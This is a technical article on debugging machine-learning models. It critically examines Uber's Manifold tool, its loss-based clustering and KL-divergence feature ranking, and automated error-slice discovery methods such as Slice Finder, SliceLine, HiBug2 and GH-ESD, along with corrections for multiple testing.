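Chance could also have produced the improvement, because the tool formed the segments from the same losses that the team then compared. Suppose the extra features are useless, and each model's loss on a delivery is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.8, independently of the other model's. Clustering the deliveries into four segments gives one for each combination of losses. In one segment, the new model's loss is 0.4 lower than the original's on every delivery, and in another it is 0.4 higher. Neither difference would help the team predict how the models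 will compare on future deliveries.

The Uber Eats result was less suspicious than this because the engineers didn't report any segment where the new model did worse. But "no improvement" could include a small decline, and a slight gain in one segment out of four is weak evidence.

*Selective inference for k-means clustering* (Chen and Witten, 2022) shows that ordinary tests for a difference between two k-means clusters produce too many false positives, and derives a corrected test. That test compares the averages of two clusters, whereas the Uber Eats team needed to compare two models within one cluster. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) cautions that a method calibrated for one target does not necessarily work for another.

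Fresh data alone would not solve the problem. Gao, Bien and Witten (2020), in *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering*, found that false positives persist even when researchers define the groups on one dataset and test them on another. In Manifold's case, this happens because the team would need both models' losses on a new delivery to assign it to one of the four segments, and those losses are what they want to compare.

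One way around this is to describe the hard segment by its features (for example, long trips from newly listed restaurants) and compare the models on new deliveries that fit the description. The description must use only what the team knows before the delivery arrives.

As a second check, the team could shuffle the extra features' values among the deliveries so that they cannot help, then retrain the new model, cluster again and record the gain in the hardest segment. If they did this 19 times and the original extra features were useless, the original gain would be the largest of the 20 only about one time in 20. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* describes a similar approach in biology, where a method called ClusterDE reruns an analysis on artificial data containing only one cluster to see how many differences appear anyway.

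### Objections from the 2018 paper

Zhang and colleagues considered clustering by loss for the prototype but decided against it. Users struggled to understand why certain points belonged together when neither model was clearly better on them, particularly when the losses came from several models. This also made it hard to decide how to combine the models. Instance 6 in the example above would cause this kind of confusion.

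The other objection was that features derived from small clusters tended to overfit, or capture accidents of the training data, though the evidence for this was preliminary. For example, an engineer might replace the hour of day with a number showing how much more often that hour occurs in one group of errors than in another, then train a new model on this number. If a cluster has 20 instances spread over 24 hours, a single instance can change the value for an hour considerably.

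The researchers still thought that semi-supervised clustering, which uses some human guidance, could eventually suggest segments, but first they wanted to study how users divided the data. The production version instead used ordinary k-means, but let users change the number of segments and see the result immediately. In the open-source release, users can also define the groups themselves by loss, ground truth or feature values, as Li explained when announcing it.

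Manual grouping answers the first objection quite well, since a user who selects "night-time trips with a loss above 1" knows exactly what the group contains. But it avoids automatic clustering, so the user has to know what to look for. Incoherent groups are also a problem outside Manifold. *HiBug2* (2025), a paper on a tool for debugging image models, cites several studies in which methods for finding groups of errors often failed to produce coherent ones.

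Combining models remains difficult. The README suggests using whichever model does better on a given segment, but a new instance has no ground truth and therefore no loss, so the team can't directly tell which segment it belongs to. They would have to train another model to predict the segment from the features, and that may not be possible.

Neither Li's announcement nor the README describes a safeguard against overfitting. Using a few large segments should reduce the risk, but a team that derives features from them would still need to test the retrained model on separate data.

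### A bad segment made of noise

Clustering by loss finds a bad segment even when the model has no correctable fault. Suppose 7,000 of 10,000 deliveries arrive on time, lateness is pure chance and unrelated to any feature, and a model gives every delivery a 0.7 probability of being on time. The model is calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match the observed frequencies.

The model predicts "on time" for every delivery and is wrong on 30% of them. Its log loss is 0.36 on each correct prediction and 1.20 on each wrong one. With two segments, k-means therefore puts the 7,000 correct predictions in a "good" segment and the 3,000 wrong ones in a "bad" segment. The deliveries in the bad segment have nothing in common except that they were late.

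Adding a second model would not expose the problem if that model also gives every delivery 0.7. It would have the same losses as the first, and the bad segment would look "hard for both". Comparing the features might not help either, because some feature will differ slightly between the segments by chance, and any ranking by divergence puts some feature first.

Now suppose that rain does matter, and that half of the 2,000 deliveries made in rain are late, compared with a quarter of the other 8,000. The total is still 3,000 late deliveries, so a model that always gives 0.7 produces the same two segments and the same chart. But rain now accounts for 33% of the bad segment and only 14% of the good one. A model that gave 0.5 in rain and 0.75 otherwise would reduce the average loss from 0.61 to 0.59.

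The improvement is much smaller than the gap between the segments suggests. The original model's average loss is 0.78 on rainy deliveries and 0.57 on dry ones, a difference of 0.21, compared with 0.84 between the segments. K-means groups deliveries partly by their outcomes, so the high-loss segment reflects chance as well as any real weakness in the model.

*Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* defines an error slice as a group whose average loss exceeds the overall average by a set margin and that is as coherent as possible, so that people can interpret it. Clustering by loss finds groups with high average loss but does not ensure that they are coherent. *Statistical Testing Framework for Clustering Pipelines by Selective Inference* (2026) treats whether clusters reflect real structure or noise as a central question in clustering. Even a statistically perfect separation between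 high and low losses would not answer that question for Manifold's segments, as the delivery example shows.

### The released software and its upkeep

Uber first wrote Manifold's heavy computations in Python, using standard data-processing and machine learning libraries. This made the tool harder to integrate with other systems, such as Michelangelo, the company's machine learning platform, so the engineers added a version that runs entirely in the browser. One component converts data into Manifold's format, another does the clustering and other calculations, and a third draws the charts.

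When the calculations ran in ordinary JavaScript, the browser could take more than ten seconds to respond each time a user changed the number of segments. The engineers rewrote them with TensorFlow.js, a library that can use the computer's graphics processor, and reduced the wait to less than a second. K-means suits a graphics processor because the squared differences it needs don't depend on one another, so the processor can calculate many of them at once. With 10,000 instances, two models and four segments, each pass needs 80,000 squared differences.

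The open-source version added maps for location data and support for Jupyter, a notebook program popular with data scientists. Li's announcement listed binary classification and regression as supported tasks, but not classification with three classes, as in the horror-author study.

Uber appears to have stopped developing Manifold. In mid-November 2026, Enterprise DNA's *Maniford*, an automatically compiled directory entry that misspells the tool's name, listed 646 days since the last commit to the GitHub repository. That agrees with the Ecosyste.ms copy of May 2025, which dates the last push to 5 February 2025. The latest version, 1.1.4, came out on 13 January 2020, six days after Li announced the open-source release. The median wait for a first reply to an issue was almost four years.

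The Ecosyste.ms copy also showed 83 open issues, but this overstates the number of reported problems because GitHub counts pull requests (proposed code changes) as issues. Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / uber / manifold issue stats*, from February 2025, counted only 22 issues in the project's history and 81 pull requests. A bot that proposes software package updates had opened 76 of the pull requests. Enterprise DNA gives 30 open issues for November 2026, but it is unclear whether this includes pull requests.

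Few people seem to install the package now. Ecosyste.ms recorded 51 downloads of *@mlvis/manifold* in a month in early 2026. In May 2025 the README still described the project as "stable and being incubated for long-term support", but a team considering it today can't count on that. Anyone with stored predictions and ground truth can do the clustering without the package or Uber's support, by computing the losses and running k-means with a standard library.

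## Explaining a group of errors by its features

After finding a group of badly predicted deliveries, an analyst needs to know what they have in common. In its second step, Manifold compares two groups feature by feature, usually one with high errors and one with low errors. If 40% of the high-error deliveries took place in rain and only 15% of the low-error ones did, she has a reason to investigate rain.

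In the released version, the user puts one or more segments into each of two groups. The tool plots each feature's distribution in both groups, using curves for numbers, bars for categories and a heatmap for locations. It ranks the features by how much the two distributions differ.

For text, the 2018 prototype used a table with a row for each word or phrase and a column for each class. Red and blue bars showed how prominent a word was in the selected excerpts, and a grey bar showed the same for all of a class's excerpts. Users could sort by one bar or by the difference between two. Sorting by the difference finds the words that distinguish the groups, while sorting by one bar brings up common words even if they are equally common elsewhere. The data scientist in the horror-author study arrived at "old" by sorting by one bar.

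Manifold's Feature Attribution view scores features using only their values in the groups the user has chosen, so a feature that the model never received can rank first. These scores don't divide a prediction among the input features, as attribution methods such as Shapley values usually do. If an analyst adds a column for rain to the uploaded data and it ranks high, rain may be worth adding to the model, but its rank doesn't mean that the model already relies on it.

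### KL divergence

The ranking uses Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another. The calculation starts by sorting a feature's values into bins. If pᵢ is the share of the first group that falls in bin i, and qᵢ is the share of the second group, then:

D(P‖Q) = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

The logarithm is positive for bins where the first group has the larger share and negative where it has the smaller share. The sum is zero if the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural.

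Suppose couriers made 80% of the first group's deliveries by bicycle and 20% by car, while the second group is evenly split. The divergence depends on which group comes first:

D(P‖Q) = 0.8 ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.5) = 0.193 nats

D(Q‖P) = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.2) = 0.223 nats

Neither number shows whether the first group has more or fewer bicycles. Swapping "bicycle" and "car" would leave both numbers unchanged, so the analyst still has to look at the chart.

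The order of the two groups can change how the features rank. Suppose 50% of the errors and 20% of the other deliveries happened at night, while 20% of the errors and 50% of the others happened in rain. With the errors as the first group, night scores 0.223 and rain 0.193. With the errors as the second group, the scores swap and rain ranks first.

Rare values make the gap wider. If newly listed restaurants account for 10% of the errors but 0.1% of the other deliveries, the divergence is 0.367 with the errors first and 0.100 with them second. Putting the errors first is usually better for diagnosis because it gives more weight to values that are common among the errors and rare elsewhere. Adding the two divergences gives a score that doesn't depend on the order.

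### Bins

Wide bins can hide a difference between the errors and the other deliveries, because merging bins can lower the divergence but never raise it. Suppose a day is divided into four six-hour bins, which contain 10%, 40%, 40% and 10% of the errors, while the other deliveries are spread evenly. The divergence is 0.193. With two twelve-hour bins, each bin contains half of each group, and the divergence is zero.

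Dividing a feature into many narrow bins increases the divergence that arises by chance. If two groups of n and m instances come from the same distribution, a feature with k bins has an average divergence of roughly (k − 1)/2 × (1/n + 1/m), as long as the bins are reasonably full. With 1,000 deliveries in each group, that is 0.001 for a yes-or-no feature and about 0.1 for a feature with 100 equally common values, such as the neighbourhood. A yes-or-no feature that applies to 50% of one group and 40% of the other scores only 0.020, so an irrelevant neighbourhood feature would rank well above this real difference.

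An empty bin can be even more disruptive. If a value occurs once among 100 errors and never among 1,000 other deliveries, the formula divides by zero and the divergence is infinite. *Estimation of KL Divergence* (2016) points out that putting sample proportions straight into the formula produces an estimate with infinite bias. The remedy it proposes is to add a constant c to each of the second group's k bin counts before converting them to proportions:

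qᵢ = (Nᵢ + c) / (n + kc)

Here Nᵢ is the count in bin i and n is the size of the second group. For a yes-or-no feature with the counts above, reducing c from 0.5 to 0.001 raises the divergence from 0.021 to 0.082. Both values result from a single delivery and are at least as high as the divergence of the feature with the real difference.

The README doesn't specify the direction of the comparison, the width of the bins or the treatment of empty ones. Anyone who wants to reproduce a ranking exactly would have to look in the source code.

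### Two readings of the same measure

The 2018 paper uses KL divergence in two contradictory ways. In the text version, a chart above each column compares the selected excerpts with all the excerpts of that class. In the horror-author study, this chart had the largest area for Poe. Zhang and colleagues took this to mean that the selected excerpts were most similar to Poe's, but by definition the class with the largest divergence is the least similar.

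Their conclusion is plausible because Poe had written most of the selected excerpts. A caption also calls the chart a similarity measure, so the chart may show some inverted form of the divergence. But the paper gives no formula for inverting it, and the interpretation in the text could be backwards.

In the same paper's bicycle study, a low divergence has its usual meaning, that a feature does not distinguish the groups. The README also treats a higher score as a greater difference. Someone unsure how a particular chart works can compare a group with itself, which should give a divergence of zero.

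### The safety-incident case

Uber's safety team wanted to know why its model missed some trips with safety incidents, so it compared the false negatives with the true positives.

Five features, which Uber's engineers call A to E, had noticeably different distributions in the two groups. The false negatives tended to have low values for A, B, C and D. The account is inconsistent about E.

This comparison could not show what low values usually meant, because the team had removed every trip without an incident. Low values might have been faulty readings that occurred mainly in a few unusual incident trips, in which case the team should repair the data. Or they might have been typical of trips without incidents, in which case the model had learned to associate them with safety.

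So the team compared all the positive trips with all the negative ones. Most negative trips also had low values on these features, which supported the second explanation. The model tended to predict "negative" when the values were low, even for some trips that were positive. The team concluded that the model was "over-indexing" on these features, or relying on them too much.

The comparisons don't establish that last point. True positives and false negatives have different model scores by definition, so the features that most influence the score will usually differ between the two groups as well, whether the model uses those features well or badly.

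Suppose 8,000 of 10,000 trips have low values for these features, and 40 of those involve an incident, a rate of 0.5%. The other 2,000 trips have high values and 60 incidents, a rate of 3%. A model that flags only the trips with high values finds 60 incidents and misses the 40 with low values. To catch those 40 using these features alone, the model would have to flag all 8,000 trips with low values, so it may already be relying on the features as much as it should.

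The team could have tested for over-reliance by comparing the model's average predicted probability for low-value trips with their actual incident rate. If the model predicted 0.1% and the actual rate was 0.5%, it was underestimating their risk. If it also predicted 0.5%, its use of the features was right on average for these trips, and the team needed another way to identify the dangerous ones. This check requires only stored predictions and ground truth.

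The engineers suggested either finding more features that separate false negatives from true negatives or training a separate model for trips with low values. Adding features would help when the predicted and actual rates agree. Training a separate model adds no information about any trip, so it would help only if the original model had missed a pattern in the existing features of low-value trips. The engineers don't report whether the team tried either remedy or how many false negatives it removed.

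### The bike-rental study

The bike-rental study goes further and ends with a retrained model. Zhang and colleagues used a public dataset with about 11,000 training rows and 6,500 test rows. The task was to predict hourly bicycle rentals from the date and time, season, weather, temperature, humidity, wind speed and whether the day was a holiday or working day.

The data also included the number of rentals by registered users and by casual users. These two counts add up to the total, and their correlations with it were 0.98 and 0.67. The user removed both columns to prevent leakage, where a model learns from information it would not have when making a real prediction.

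The study measured error by RMSLE, the root mean squared logarithmic error. This takes the difference between ln(prediction + 1) and ln(actual rentals + 1) for each hour, squares the differences, averages them and takes the square root. The error therefore depends roughly on the ratio of predicted to actual rentals, so predicting 120 rentals when there were 100 adds about as much error as predicting 1,200 when there were 1,000.

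The user trained five models with default settings. Gradient-boosted trees had the lowest error, 0.357, followed by a random forest with 0.364. The other three models had much higher errors, with 0.731 for k-nearest neighbours, 0.968 for linear regression and 1.159 for a simple neural network. In gradient boosting, each new tree is trained to correct the residuals left by the earlier ones.

She then plotted the residuals of the two best models against each other. The points were most spread out in the quadrant where both models under-predicted, which she took as a tendency to under-predict. However, the plot shows errors as numbers of bicycles, while RMSLE depends on ratios. An under-prediction of 60 adds little to RMSLE in an hour with 600 rentals and a lot in an hour with 80, but the two points look equally bad on the plot.

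To compare features, she selected the hours that both models over-predicted and those that both under-predicted. Month, weather and season had low divergence scores, while hour, temperature and wind speed scored relatively high.

Some of the gap in this ranking may come from the number of bins, since season and weather have only four categories each, while hour has 24 values and temperature and wind speed can have many. Temperature also rises and falls with the time of day, so it could have ranked high partly because hour did.

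The user turned the high-ranking features into new ones with encoders, functions that replace each value of a feature with the difference between the two groups at that value. For the hour of day, 5 p.m. became 103, 2 a.m. became 94, 10 p.m. became −60 and 6 a.m. became −69. These appear to be differences in counts, so 5 p.m. would have occurred 103 more times in one group than in the other.

An encoder adds no information about a row beyond the original feature, since every 5 p.m. row gets the same value, 103. It can still help by giving similar values to hours with similar errors, so that a tree needs fewer splits to separate those hours from the rest. But the values are computed from residuals, which depend on the recorded answers, and Zhang and colleagues don't specify which rows they used to compute them. If those rows were also used to calculate the final score, part of the improvement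 would be artificial.

Finally, the user built a stacking model, which learns from the outputs of other models, and gave it the derived features. The error fell from 0.357 to 0.341, a reduction of about 4%. The new model differed from the gradient-boosted trees in two ways, and the study reports only two of the four results needed to separate them:

| Model | Original features | With derived features |
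|---|---|---|
| Gradient-boosted trees | 0.357 | Not reported |
| Stacking model | Not reported | 0.341 |

Stacking often reduces error without any new features, so either stacking or the derived features could account for all of the improvement here. Zhang and colleagues present the study as a demonstration of a complete workflow. It does show that a user can get from a scatterplot to a better model, but it provides almost no evidence that the divergence ranking picked the right features.

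A stacking model without the derived features would have been a useful control. Another would have kept the encoders but shuffled their values, so that 5 p.m. might receive −60 and 6 a.m. might receive 94. If the error still fell to 0.341, the values the user derived from the two groups would have contributed nothing.

### Errors caused by a combination

A feature can be essential to an explanation and still have a divergence of zero. Suppose half of a delivery company's restaurants record distances in miles and half in kilometres, and its couriers are split the same way, independently of the restaurants. Suppose also that a model fails exactly when an order's restaurant and courier use different units.

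| Restaurant's unit | Courier's unit | Deliveries | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miles | Miles | 1,000 | Correct |
| Miles | Kilometres | 1,000 | Error |
| Kilometres | Miles | 1,000 | Error |
| Kilometres | Kilometres | 1,000 | Correct |

Half of the errors involve a restaurant that uses miles, and so do half of the correct predictions. The same proportions hold for couriers who use miles. Both features therefore have a divergence of zero and would tie for last in the ranking, even though together they explain every error.

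A new feature recording whether the units match would separate the groups completely, but someone would have to think of it first. Otherwise, pairs of features can be tested. Thirty features make 435 pairs, which is manageable for a computer, but the number grows quickly for combinations of three or four. A standard decision tree would not reliably find the problem because it chooses one feature at a time, and splitting first on either unit alone does not help separate the groups.

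### A harmless feature that ranks first

The opposite mistake occurs when a feature with no effect on the errors ranks above the real cause. Suppose rain slows couriers and a model doesn't account for it. It rained during 60% of the badly predicted deliveries and 20% of the others. The company's weather column comes from an airport some distance away and matches the local weather only 80% of the time. The company also adds a bad-weather surcharge, which matches the local weather 90% of the time and has no effect on delivery times.

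An accurate record of local rain would have a divergence of 0.382. The airport's record has a divergence of 0.122 and the surcharge 0.227, assuming that mismatches are equally common in both groups. The surcharge ranks first because it is the more accurate record of the rain. An engineer who removed it from the model's inputs would not fix the errors, and might lose the best available indicator of their cause.

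Query access would show whether the model uses the surcharge, but not whether the surcharge delays anybody.

### Groups with different shares of positives

A feature can also rank high because one group has more positive cases than the other. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 deliveries are late. Night-time orders make up 600 of the late deliveries and 1,800 of the 9,000 on-time ones, so 25% of night-time orders and about 5% of the rest are late. A model that gives exactly these probabilities predicts "on time" for every delivery, because both are below 50%.

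The model's errors are the 1,000 late deliveries, of which 60% took place at night, compared with 20% of the correctly predicted deliveries. The feature has a divergence of 0.382 although the model uses it perfectly. If the model had not used the hour and had given every delivery a 10% chance of being late, it would have produced the same errors and the same divergence. The ranking therefore does not show whether a model makes full use of a feature or none.

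Comparing predicted and actual rates, which could have tested for over-reliance in the safety case, works here too. The first model's predicted rate for night-time orders matches the actual rate of 25%, while the second model's 10% is much too low. Comparing errors only with correct predictions that have the same recorded outcome, as the safety team first did, prevents a difference in the share of positives from creating a divergence. That method isn't possible in this example because the model got every late delivery wrong.

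### What a high rank licenses

A high rank shows only that the feature's values are distributed differently in the two groups, and even that needs a check against chance. An analyst can shuffle the group labels among the instances, recompute every feature's divergence and record the largest. If she does this 99 times and the largest divergence under the original labels is higher than all 99, chance is an unlikely explanation. Using the largest divergence each time accounts for the number of features and their different numbers of bins.

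The difference in distributions does not show that the model uses the feature, that it uses it badly, or that changing the feature would reduce the errors. A low rank doesn't rule a feature out either, as the mismatched units show.

Uber's descriptions vary on whether the feature comparison identifies causes or only correlations. In the README, Uber claims only that a feature with a higher divergence is more likely to correlate with whatever separates the groups. Li, announcing the open-source release, wrote that the tool helps engineers diagnose the "root causes" of performance problems. One researcher who had used the prototype credited it with finding "the most influential n-grams that led to the discrepancy", which is a causal claim that the feature comparison cannot support.

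Zhang and colleagues cautioned that an explanation need not be causal. They noted that one symptom can have several explanations, and they left testing these to the refinement phase. For that test to be informative, the retrained model has to differ from the old one only in the change that the explanation suggested, and the user has to measure both models on data that wasn't used to choose that change.

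## Finding subgroups where a model fails and testing whether they are real

A slice is a group that an analyst can describe in words, such as "night-time trips in rain". She can check a suspected weakness in a slice on data that wasn't used to find it, which she can't do with Manifold's loss-based segments.

Manifold's users can build slices by hand with filters. *AutoSlicer* (2022), which proposes an automatic method, lists Manifold among the tools that work this way. But there are too many possible slices to try by hand. Thirty yes-or-no features give 60 slices with one condition, 1,740 with two and 32,480 with three. An algorithm can search these slices and report the worst, but among so many, some will look bad by chance.

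### The definition of an error slice

*Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* writes the condition for an error slice, that its average loss exceeds the overall average by a set margin, as:

E[loss | S] > E[loss] + ε

Here S is the slice, ε is the margin the analyst chooses, and E is an average over the population the data came from. A test set gives only estimates of these averages, so a slice can meet the condition in the test set and fail it in the population.

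Some methods compare a slice with the rest of the data instead of with the overall average, which can change whether a large slice counts as an error slice. Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*, trained a random forest on census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. The model's average log loss was 0.41 for 20,000 men, 0.22 for 10,000 women and 0.35 overall. The men's loss exceeds the women's by 0.19 but the overall average by only 0.06, because men make up two-thirds of the data in that average. With a margin of 0.1, men therefore count as an error slice only when compared with women.

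As with Manifold's segments, a high loss for men does not necessarily mean the model has a fault that can be fixed. Men's incomes may be harder to predict from the recorded features.

### Slice Finder

Chung and colleagues built Slice Finder to search for slices automatically. A slice in their system is a combination of feature conditions, such as "country = Germany and education = Bachelors". The main search works as follows:

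1. Divide each numeric feature into ranges, and merge the rare values of each categorical feature into "other values".
2. List every slice with a single condition.
3. Compute each slice's effect size, and keep those that reach a threshold T as candidates.
4. Test the candidates for statistical significance, starting with the largest slices, and report those that pass.
5. Add one more condition to each slice that failed either check, and repeat from step 3. Stop after finding k slices or running out of combinations.

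The effect size measures how far apart the slice's losses are from those of the other instances, relative to how much losses vary:

φ = √2 × (L₁ − L₂) / √(σ₁² + σ₂²)

L₁ and σ₁² are the average and variance of the losses in the slice, and L₂ and σ₂² are the average and variance for the rest of the data. An effect size of 1 means the averages are one standard deviation apart. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

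In the census data, people in professional occupations had a higher average loss (0.45) than men, but a smaller effect size (0.18, compared with 0.28 for men). The comparison group for professionals was everyone else in the data, with an average loss of about 0.33, and the comparison group for men was women, with an average loss of 0.22.

The significance check is Welch's t-test, which also takes the number of instances into account:

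t = (L₁ − L₂) / √(σ₁²/n₁ + σ₂²/n₂)

Slice Finder needs to check both statistical significance and effect size because the t-statistic grows with the amount of data and the effect size does not. With 20,000 men and 10,000 women, a gap in loss of 0.02 would be statistically significant, but its effect size would be about 0.03, too small to matter. In a slice of 20 people, a large effect size could easily be due to chance.

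The search can find faults that a ranking of single features misses. In the earlier example of a model that failed when a restaurant and a courier used different units, neither unit alone was related to the errors. Slice Finder would therefore move on to pairs of conditions and find "restaurant in miles, courier in kilometres" and the reverse.

Chung and colleagues also tried a decision tree, which divides the data into groups that can't overlap. In a test with artificial data, they chose slices at random and flipped half of the labels in them. The search recovered these slices more accurately than the tree, and k-means clustering did much worse than either. On real data, the clusters' average effect size was around zero. The clustering result doesn't apply directly to Manifold, because k-means grouped instances with similar features, while Manifold's clustering uses losses.

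The same search can compare two models if it uses the new model's loss minus the old model's as the loss for each instance. It then finds describable groups for which the new model performs worse. The Uber Eats team could have reversed the subtraction to look for kinds of delivery where the extra features improved predictions.

Once Slice Finder reports a slice, it never examines narrower slices within it. This keeps the list short, but if "men" passes both checks, the search won't reach "men with doctorates", where the model may perform far worse.

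### SliceLine

Sagadeeva and Boehm objected to this rule because it might hide the slices with the largest errors. Sagadeeva and Boehm (2021), in *SliceLine*, replaced the two checks with one score:

score = α × (r − 1) − (1 − α) × (n/m − 1)

The ratio r is the slice's average error divided by the overall average error, n is the number of instances in the dataset, and m is the number in the slice. The first part of the formula raises the score when the slice's error is high, and the second lowers it when the slice is small. The analyst sets the weight α. The whole dataset always scores zero, and SliceLine reports the K slices with the highest scores above zero.

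Suppose a model gets 1,000 of 10,000 deliveries wrong, an error rate of 10%. Of 500 deliveries made at night in rain, it gets 150 wrong, or 30%. Then r is 3 and n/m is 20. With α = 0.95, the score is 0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 19 = 0.95. The table compares this slice with a broader one and a narrower one.

| Slice | Deliveries | Errors | Error rate | Score, α = 0.95 | Score, α = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
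| Rain | 2,000 | 400 | 20% | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Rain, night | 500 | 150 | 30% | 0.95 | −0.10 |
| Rain, night, new restaurant | 100 | 60 | 60% | −0.20 | −5.40 |

A small change in α reverses the order of the first two slices, and the slice with by far the highest error rate scores below zero in both columns. An analyst should therefore try several values of α before concluding that a model has no bad slices.

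The value 0.5 is a particularly poor choice. Sagadeeva and Boehm call the two parts of the score balanced at that value, and their listing of the algorithm gives it as the default. But r equals the slice's share of all errors divided by its share of the data, so at α = 0.5 the formula reduces to:

score = (share of errors − 1) / (2 × share of data)

No slice can contain more than all of the errors, so this score is never above zero. With the formula as printed and α at 0.5 or lower, SliceLine would report no slices, however badly the model did on some group.

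The score's main advantage is that it lets SliceLine skip most combinations without missing any of the best ones. Adding a condition to a slice can only remove instances, so a narrower slice never has more instances or more total error than the broader slice containing it. SliceLine uses these limits to calculate the highest score any narrower slice could reach.

Suppose scooters made 300 of the deliveries above and the model got 45 of them wrong, an error rate of 15%, which is well above average. By default, a slice must contain at least 1% of the data or 32 instances, whichever is larger, which here means 100 deliveries. With α = 0.95, it also needs at least 63 errors to score above zero. No slice of scooter deliveries can have more than 45 errors, so SliceLine discards every combination that includes scooters. It also discards combinations that couldn't beat the lowest score on its current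 list of K slices.

*Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (2025) describes the same search on images with recorded properties, combining conditions such as a person's gender and how much of the person is hidden. Most image and text collections lack such records.

### Slices in images and text

Image data has no columns for features such as "bicycle behind a person", and pixels are useless as conditions for defining subgroups. Methods for images therefore either group similar images and then look for a description, or create descriptions first and search through them.

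Early methods began by finding the groups. Domino, published in 2022, used CLIP, a model that converts images and captions into comparable embeddings. Domino clustered images with similar embeddings and similar model errors, then retrieved the text closest to each cluster. Spotlight, from the same year, looked for regions of high loss in the embeddings of the model under study.

*HiBug2* criticises such clusters as incoherent and gives "a photo of setup by banana" as an example of the descriptions they can produce. HiBug2 instead describes the images first and then looks for slices. A multimodal language model proposes attributes of the main object, the background and the whole image, such as pose, setting and lighting, and tags every image with a value for each attribute. HiBug2 searches the resulting table of tags much as SliceLine searches a feature table, dropping slices with fewer than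 ten images and slices on which the model being diagnosed does better than on a broader slice.

A slice of ten images can show a high error rate by chance. If a model's error rate is 20% everywhere, a slice of that size has about a 3% chance of containing five or more errors. Among 1,000 such slices, about 33 would show an error rate of at least 50%, even though the model is no weaker on them than elsewhere.

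*VISLIX* (Yan, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) still uses clusters but adapts them to object detectors, which can be right about one object in an image and wrong about another. It uses an outside model to embed each mistaken detection together with an area twice its size, then clusters the embeddings. In one example, a car detector's mistake involved three barrels, and the larger area showed that they were in a motorcycle's sidecar. To describe a cluster, one language model questions another that can process the image, for up to ten rounds. Users can also type in a weakness they suspect.

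Tags don't describe relationships between objects well, such as a dumpster that looks like a truck. *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025, not the designers of Manifold) uses whole sentences instead. Language models write hypotheses such as "bicycle partially occluded by a person". For each object, a vision-language model answers whether the hypothesis applies, and the relative probabilities it assigns to "yes" and "no" give a score between 0 and 1. GH-ESD keeps a hypothesis if the detector's errors become more common as the score rises.

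GH-ESD measures that trend by sorting the objects by score, fitting a line within each of many overlapping windows and taking the steepest slope. A window can contain as few as five objects, and the steepest of many slopes will tend to be positive even when errors are random. The researchers also tried a rank-correlation test with a significance requirement, which did about equally well. It remained stable after a correction for multiple tests, so it seems safer.

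The researchers evaluated GH-ESD on GESD, a benchmark of more than 12,000 images in which experts had defined 21 weaknesses of object detectors and annotators had marked the matching errors. GH-ESD reached a Precision@10 of 0.73, compared with 0.63 for HiBug2. Precision@10 is the share of the ten highest-ranked examples in a discovered slice that belong to the true slice. Outside the defined slices, the researchers had replaced the detectors' predictions with the correct answers, which removed the scattered, accidental errors that make real slices hard to tell from chance groupings.

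For text, *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to label each example according to a criterion that the user writes. For instance, an analyst could have reviews labeled as sarcastic or not and compare the error rates of the two groups. The user has to think of the criterion, but the data doesn't need an existing feature for it.

*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) explains errors without using outside models. It works with concept bottleneck models, neural networks that predict a set of named concepts and then use only those to choose the answer. A network for skin images might predict "asymmetry" before "melanoma". CB-SLICE groups misclassified examples by their predicted concepts and changes one concept at a time to see which matter. On a task of adding two handwritten digits, it found a group in which the network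 classified a 3 as a 2 and answered 5 instead of 6. A method that used only the final answers could have found the group, but not which digit the network had misclassified.

CB-SLICE requires someone to label the concepts and train this particular kind of network, so it is not model-agnostic. Spotlight is not model-agnostic either. The other methods use outside models to describe the data, and need only the outputs of the model under study to find slices.

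| Method | How it forms slices | Needs the internals of the model under study? |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlight | High-loss regions of the model's own embeddings | Yes |
| Domino | Clusters of CLIP embeddings with similar mistakes | No |
| HiBug2 | Combinations of generated tags | No |
| VISLIX | Clusters of mistaken detections, using an outside model's embeddings | No |
| GH-ESD | Written hypotheses that an outside model matches to objects | No |
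| CB-SLICE | Clusters of the model's own concept predictions | Yes |

Published scores for these methods are hard to compare. On Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs in which the background is a misleading clue, *GH-ESD* reports a Precision@10 of 1.00 for Domino. Konforti and colleagues measured 0.53 for Domino on an ordinary neural network, but they prepared the validation images differently and chose the number of slices by an automatic rule. They also found that only 5% of all the images in the matching slices belonged to the true error slices, so ten well-chosen images can make a slice look much more coherent than it is.

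### Two hundred slices at 5%

A significance test at the 5% level gives a false alarm in one of every 20 cases where there is no real difference. If an analyst tests 200 slices and the model does equally well on all of them, she should expect about ten false alarms. This average holds even if the slices overlap, although overlapping slices tend to produce false alarms together. Chung and colleagues point out that eight independent tests have a 34% chance of giving at least one false alarm. For 200 independent tests, the chance is more than 99.99%.

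The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so each of the 200 slices would need a p-value below 0.00025. (A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if there is no real difference.) The correction keeps the chance of any false finding below 5%, but it also misses many real weaknesses.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the false discovery rate, the average share of false findings among those reported. The analyst sorts the p-values of L slices from smallest to largest and finds the last position r at which:

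p-value ≤ q × r / L

She then reports the first r slices. With 200 slices and a limit q of 10%, the smallest p-value must be at most 0.0005 if it is the only finding. If 20 slices qualify together, the largest of their p-values can be as high as 0.01.

Slice Finder uses α-investing because the number of slices it will test isn't known in advance. The method starts with a budget for false findings. Each test draws on this budget, and a significant result restores part of it. Slice Finder commits the whole budget to every test, on the assumption that the real weaknesses come early in its order, so a test without a significant result can leave little for later slices.

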